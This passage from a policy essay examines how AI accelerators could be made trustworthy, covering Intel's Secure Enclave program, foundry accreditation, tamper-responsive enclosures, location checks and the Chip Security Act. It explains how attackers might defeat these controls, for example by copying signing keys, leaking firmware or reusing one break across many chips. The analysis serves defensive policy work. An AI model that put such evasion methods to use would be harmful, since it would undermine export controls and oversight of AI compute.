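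The US government has been paying Intel to make advanced military chips in the United States. RAMP-C, a pilot program that began in 2021, paid Nvidia and other companies to run test chips on Intel's most advanced process, 18A. Intel (2026) announced the pilot's completion on 28 July. According to *Intel Foundry Wraps RAMP-C, Shifts Focus to Secure Enclave* (Smith, 2026), participants can now move to the larger Secure Enclave program for higher volumes. Secure Enclave is a manufacturing program and is unrelated to the similarly named secure enclosures that protect finished devices.

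The government announced Intel's Secure Enclave award in September 2024 as an effort, overseen by the Pentagon, to build production capacity for the military's particular needs (Albon, 2024, *Pentagon to oversee $3 billion effort to strengthen microchip supply*). That November it finalized the award at up to $3 billion from the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chipmaking (James, 2026, *Intel closes out RAMP-C production pilot that paid Nvidia and others*). In August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel and counted the Secure Enclave money toward the price. Intel said it would still deliver the secure production.

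Whether this avoids the fate of the IBM plants depends on commercial customers, because military orders cannot keep a leading-edge factory up to date. Intel's chief executive said on 18 November 2026 that the company had just signed its first outside customer for 18A, without naming it (Rojas, 2026, *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*). Intel had by then been trying to build this business for five years. Domestic production also cannot by itself ensure that chips are free of malicious additions, as the Potomac Institute (2024) has warned.

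### How buyers and governments could trust AI accelerators

TSMC makes most of the world's AI accelerators, mainly in Taiwan. It has built plants in Arizona, but the National Academies committee expected it to keep making most of its chips in Taiwan. To rely on hardware-enabled mechanisms, governments would therefore need a way to trust chips from a foreign commercial factory. The trusted foundry program was designed to avoid that need.

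One option is to accredit the factory. Accreditation covers every chip the factory makes, can guard against diversion as well as alteration, and would involve few sites because few companies can make these chips. Estimates of the cost of adding controls for classified work to a commercial factory range from $200 million to $5 billion, though Coleman considers none of them credible without further analysis. Spread over five million accelerators, that is $40 to $1,000 per chip. The upper figure could use up most or all of the cost increase that Petrie and Aarne consider acceptable in typical circumstances. Controls that only protected chips from alteration might cost less. But American-style clearances would be hard to apply to a Taiwanese workforce, and the Pentagon's approval would give China little reason to trust a factory.

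Testing samples requires much less cooperation. A government could buy accelerators on the open market, take them apart in its own laboratory and compare them with the approved design. If an attacker altered the masks, every chip made with them would carry the change, so one sample could be enough if the laboratory could find the alteration among billions of transistors.

Changes to only some chips are much harder to detect. If a fraction *p* of a large batch is altered, the chance that *n* random samples include at least one altered chip is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance, a laboratory would need 299 samples if one chip in a hundred were altered, and about 30,000 if one in ten thousand were. At $30,000 per accelerator, destroying the samples would cost about $9 million in the first case and $900 million in the second. Sampling also cannot detect chips that the factory diverted, because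 they never enter the batch.

The parties to an agreement could instead inspect both the factory and its products. This would suit rivals best, since none of them would have to accept another's accreditation. Inspectors could compare the number of wafers started with the number of chips sold and scrapped, and choose their own samples before anyone could swap the chips. However, TSMC and its customers guard their designs, and an inspector who learns how a mechanism works may also learn how to defeat it. Chinese inspections in Taiwan would also be politically difficult. The Pentagon's programs offer no precedent for inspections by rivals, because their inspectors all answered to one government.

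For an American export rule, accreditation backed by production data looks like the most practical choice, because the United States would only have to satisfy itself. An agreement between rivals probably needs joint inspection. If Coleman's panel is right about the risks, inspectors could skip most of the secret wafer process and concentrate on the mechanism's design, then on packaging, final testing and key loading, where they could also count the chips.

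## Protecting AI chips by the same steps

A mechanism that is sound when the accelerator leaves the factory still has to survive for years in the owner's building. Some AI governance writers cite the military as evidence that this is possible, but they have drawn little from its methods. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) that variants of hardware-enabled mechanisms are "already widely used in defense products." The report names commercial examples, such as the iPhone component that blocks unauthorized apps, but no military ones. Petrie and Aarne mention only "rumors" of private US government projects that may have more advanced defenses.

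*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses "anti-tamper" for any measure that makes physical tampering harder, and the techniques it discusses come mostly from academic research and commercial security devices. An earlier CNAS report, *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), recommended a federal working group that would include Defense Department staff. These proposals take some vocabulary, some reassurance and the hope of military expertise from the defense programs, but they hardly mention the defense procedure itself, perhaps because so little of the work is public. The procedure's steps are still a sensible order for working out how to protect an accelerator.

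### What is critical in an accelerator

Offline licensing lets a chip run only while it has a valid license. In the design O'Gara and colleagues describe, a manufacturer or regulator signs each license with a private key, and the chip checks the signature with the matching public key. Each license specifies one chip and has a serial number, so the holder can't copy it to another chip or use it twice. A meter tracks a measure of use, such as clock cycles, and the chip slows down or stops when the licensed amount runs out.

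Two keys in this system must stay secret. One is the issuer's private key, which a thief could use to license every chip that accepts the issuer's signature. That key is not on the chip, so a secure enclosure around the chip does not protect it. The other is the chip's own private key, if it has one for signing reports about its location or use. Anyone who copied that key could send false reports that appear to come from the chip.

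The rest need not be secret. The holder may know exactly how the public key, license counter, meter and shut-off work, but must not be able to change them. The same goes for the firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip. It should accept only signed updates and never return to an older version with known flaws.

The shut-off is an obvious weak point, since even a perfect meter is useless if the chip's holder can disconnect it from the part that stops the chip. Petrie and Aarne would therefore route the accelerator's incoming and outgoing data through the processor that checks the rules. An attacker who merely removed that processor would also cut the accelerator off from its data.

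### Who the adversary is

CNAS distinguishes three settings by how much attackers will spend and how much they want to avoid discovery. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very anxious not to be caught. In a covertly adversarial setting, they spend substantial amounts but still want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial setting, they spend very heavily and don't care whether they are caught.

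Petrie and Aarne write that a company evading domestic rules could trust only a few employees with the secret, although dozens took part in Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. They write that a government breaking a treaty might assign hundreds of specialists if it did so secretly and thousands if it did so openly.

Smuggled chips are in an openly adversarial setting as soon as they arrive. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A setting can also become openly adversarial without the chips moving. If a country leaves a treaty and expels the inspectors, protection that had been adequate may become useless. The military has less of this problem because it already plans for an enemy to capture a missile and examine it in a laboratory.

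### Tamper-evident protection and inspections

CNAS's January 2024 report called tamper-evident protection a promising and relatively feasible next step for places that inspectors can visit. Petrie and Aarne think engineers could adapt existing seals, locks and cameras to AI data centers in two to ten person-years, partly by borrowing from nuclear monitoring. Researchers have reportedly defeated some Cold War seals, but defeating thousands of seals unnoticed in a working data center would be much harder.

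Inspectors could check a random sample of chips, as in the factory example, rather than every chip. Checking a seal doesn't destroy a $30,000 accelerator.

Inspections only work if the chips are still there when inspectors return. CNAS describes a reported case in which a smuggler bought 2,400 AI chips through a Malaysian shell company, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Chips need tamper-responsive enclosures in places inspectors can't go.

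### How a tamper-responsive enclosure works

In a common design, a fine conductor winds back and forth through the enclosure's walls. A circuit inside continuously measures the conductor's electrical resistance or its capacitance, which is its ability to store charge. If somebody drills or cuts through the wall, the conductor breaks or shifts, which changes the reading. The circuit then triggers the response, ideally within milliseconds. Other sensors can watch for unusual temperatures, light, radiation or voltage. A battery keeps the system running during shipping and when the holder disconnects the power.

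Erasing the keys is enough to protect many military secrets, because the attacker wants information and can no longer read it. The holder of an accelerator wants a working chip, so erasing the licensing keys but leaving the processor able to run may help the attacker. Petrie and Aarne therefore want tampering to disable the accelerator permanently when the mechanism is supposed to limit future use. One option is to store charge in capacitors and release it into the chip as a damaging surge. Another is to build in thousands of tiny one-time switches, called antifuses, that leave the chip inoperable once triggered. The capacitors could be added to existing accelerators, but the antifuses have to be part of the chip's design.

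An enclosure can also work without a battery by deriving a secret key from the electrical properties of its walls, which vary slightly between copies. Damaging the walls changes these properties, so the chip can no longer reconstruct the key. Losing the key stops the chip only if the chip needs something the key unlocks, such as its firmware. According to Petrie and Aarne, one rogue employee at the manufacturer could leak an unlocked copy of the firmware and make the defense useless on every chip. Reconstructing the key may also take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks unless the enclosure has active sensors.

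### Heat, data traffic and repairs

Much of the research on tamper protection concerns small, low-power devices such as smart cards, but an Nvidia B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, about as much as a small electric heater, and all of it has to cross the enclosure. A barrier between the chip and its cooler must be very thin and conduct heat well. A larger enclosure can contain the cooler, but then air or liquid needs a way through the wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest metal foam that lets air pass without leaving a straight path for an attacker's tool. For liquid cooling, they suggest a sealed loop inside the enclosure that passes its heat to a second loop outside.

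Accelerators also exchange large amounts of data with their memory and with each other. Any data that leaves the enclosure needs encryption, or an attacker could read or alter it without touching the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimated what share of an Nvidia H100's computing power this encryption would use. The table matches their estimates to enclosures of different sizes.

| What the enclosure contains | Fastest traffic leaving it | Data per second | Computing power for encryption |
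|---|---|---:|---:|
| Processor without its memory | To memory | 3,000 GB | 11% |
| One accelerator with its memory | To neighboring accelerators | 900 GB | 3% |
| A group of linked accelerators | To the wider network | 128 GB | 0.5% |

Dedicated encryption circuits could reduce the burden. Even so, the figures favor large enclosures, which are also easier to fit around existing equipment.

The need for repairs favors small enclosures. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run suffered 466 interruptions in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78 percent of the unexpected ones. Technicians can't simply open a sealed rack to replace a part, because the enclosure is meant to prevent it from being opened. The rack could carry spare accelerators and keep running after a few failures. This works better where every accelerator connects through central switches than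 in a grid, like Google's, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

False alarms are a further problem if the response destroys the chip. If each chip's enclosure gave one false alarm per century on average, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would lose 1,000 of them a year, or nearly three a day. At $30,000 each, replacing them would cost $30 million a year.

O'Gara and colleagues favor protection that operators can add to existing accelerators, because manufacturers are producing unprotected ones in growing numbers. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in mechanisms would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace those without them in frontier AI development. Adding protection sooner is therefore urgent, but the failed coatings in GAO's audit suggest that adding it to a finished design is risky. Seals on a rack avoid most of this risk. The risk is greater for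 a tamper-responsive enclosure on a 1,200-watt chip, which designers should probably plan together with the chip and its cooling.

### Testing the protection

The closest thing to a public test is FIPS 140, a US government standard for devices that hold encryption keys. It has four levels with increasingly strict physical requirements. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices on sale with the top rating, made by IBM and a company called Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken them, although researchers broke an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne still think a government could probably break the best enclosures available, and found it hard to estimate what each additional device would cost the attacker.

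A level 4 certificate would be good evidence that an enclosure has effective sensors and erases its keys when it should. It would not show a regulator how an accelerator behaves at full power or how long it would resist attack by a national laboratory. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a similar standard for AI hardware, with added requirements for high-performance chips and for side channels, which are accidental leaks of information through things like power use.

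CNAS has proposed a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of current AI chips. A prize attracts people the designers would not have thought to hire, and its result is public. But an unclaimed prize is weak evidence that the chips are secure if a foreign intelligence service would pay more for a flaw, and few outsiders have the equipment for the most difficult physical attacks.

Governments do have that equipment. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that officials with classified knowledge may be better able to judge whether an enclosure could withstand an openly hostile state. The Pentagon already runs independent evaluations of this kind. An American export rule could sensibly require certification and a public prize first, then a classified evaluation of the enclosures that survive. China would have no reason to believe the classified result, so a treaty would need to let each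 side attack samples in its own laboratories.

### Tying protection to export

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would be the first US law to require security mechanisms on exported AI chips. It was close to passing in early December 2026. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article that Senator Banks's office posted in July, lists it among three chip bills headed for the Senate's annual defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December that Senator Tim Scott had agreed to attach three chip-export bills. His was the last approval the plan needed, and congressional leaders expected to release the text within days.

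The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a mechanism for covered chips. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether a chip has been illegally diverted, but it need not be on the chip. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), it could involve facility inspections, company attestations or location signals. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections rather than random ones. Rehman is a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, but the Malaysian case shows that the objection is a good one.

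The location check shows why the act would need anti-tamper protection even though it focuses on diversion. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives after *t* seconds must have come from within *ct*/2 of the server, where *c* is the speed of light. For example, a reply that arrives after ten milliseconds came from at most 1,500 kilometers away. The check locates the signing key, so if the holder has copied the key to another device, the accelerator itself could be anywhere.

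The semiconductor industry's trade association has called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could implement them. Nvidia did not confirm this, and sending a location signal is much easier than protecting the key from a determined owner.

The act also provides for a study of further mechanisms. An amendment from Representative Bill Huizenga, published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June, would require Commerce to start the study on the day the act becomes law, in consultation with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. According to PRIA's unofficial summary, *Chip Security Act*, the Senate bill would require assessments of additional tools to prevent tampering. The study would be a good opportunity to involve the Anti-Tamper Executive Agent's engineers.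 But consultation would give the Defense Department far less power than it has over weapons, which cannot be exported without the Executive Agent's written agreement.

CNAS would make protection a condition of easier export licenses. For example, Commerce could presume approval for chips with secure location verification going to certain countries, and presume denial for chips without it. This resembles the export check on weapons but adds a useful incentive that weapon programs lack, because a manufacturer gains customers by protecting its chips well.

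### How accelerators differ from weapons

American forces normally want the protection on their own missiles to work, while the owner of an AI chip may be the attacker. Exported weapons are a closer match, because an ally may keep an American missile for decades and have many chances to open it. The anti-tamper program plans for that. Allies also have a reason not to tamper, because they want spare parts and further sales. Chip manufacturers could gain similar leverage over AI companies by withholding updates, repairs and new chips from owners who refuse inspection. This leverage would not work on buyers of smuggled chips, who have already lost the manufacturer's support.

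Accelerators also number in the millions, so inspectors can't track them as closely as a military tracks its missiles. But an attacker would have to modify thousands of them to evade a limit on large-scale training, because one unlocked accelerator is almost useless for training a leading AI model. By contrast, one captured missile may be enough to copy the technology or design a countermeasure. Modifying thousands of accelerators is possible. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from 2023 of assembly lines that converted gaming graphics cards for AI data centers, though those workers did not have to get past an enclosure that destroys the card.

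The more serious worry is that an attacker who has found one method can use it on many chips. Suppose finding the method costs *F*, each chip costs *P* to buy and *a* to attack, and a fraction *s* of the attempts succeed. For *N* unlocked chips, the average cost per chip is *F*/*N* + (*P* + *a*)/*s*. If the research costs $100 million and the attacker unlocks 100,000 chips, the research adds only $1,000 per chip. If each chip costs $30,000 to buy and $1,000 to attack, and every attempt succeeds, an unlocked chip costs $32,000. If half of the attempts destroy the chip, the cost rises to $63,000.

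These numbers are invented, but they suggest that protection has to make every later break slow and risky, as well as making the first one expensive. Protecting a weapon's secrets is different, because the first break may do most of the damage. Giving each chip its own key helps, because a stolen key then exposes only one chip. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest varying the design, so that one method of attack would work on only a fraction of the chips.

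A software flaw is worse than a physical one because exploiting it may cost almost nothing per chip, but manufacturers can repair it if licenses require up-to-date firmware. Accelerators also need protection for less time than some weapons, which stay in service for decades. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that a generation of accelerators stops being useful for frontier AI development after about three or four years, so protection that would be too weak for a missile might last long enough for a chip.

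The Pentagon and the makers of the best commercial enclosures publish little about their techniques. That secrecy is harder to reconcile with protecting AI chips, because a country that agrees to put foreign-designed mechanisms in its data centers will want to know that they can't spy on it or shut its chips down at another government's whim. Americans had similar privacy concerns about the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device from the National Security Agency with a built-in way for officials to listen in. Those concerns and the chip's technical weaknesses kept it from wide use.

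Petrie and Aarne want an open design for the processor that checks compliance with the rules. Other governments could study the design and compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. The processor would accept an update only if enough of the parties had signed it. Chip companies might object that openness exposes their intellectual property and helps people get around the protection. The best reply is to publish only the mechanism's design. The licensing logic can be public because, as with good encryption, its security should depend only on the keys.

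That reply is weaker for the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that attackers have more of an advantage in physical security than in cryptography, and knowing where the sensors are would probably save an attacker time. The United States could keep such details secret under its own export rule. Treaty partners could open the enclosure's design to one another's inspectors and accept that it would delay attackers for less time. Each could then add its own seals and keep secret what its inspectors look for on them. A simple seal contains no electronics, so the host could check it for hidden devices without learning how to forge it.
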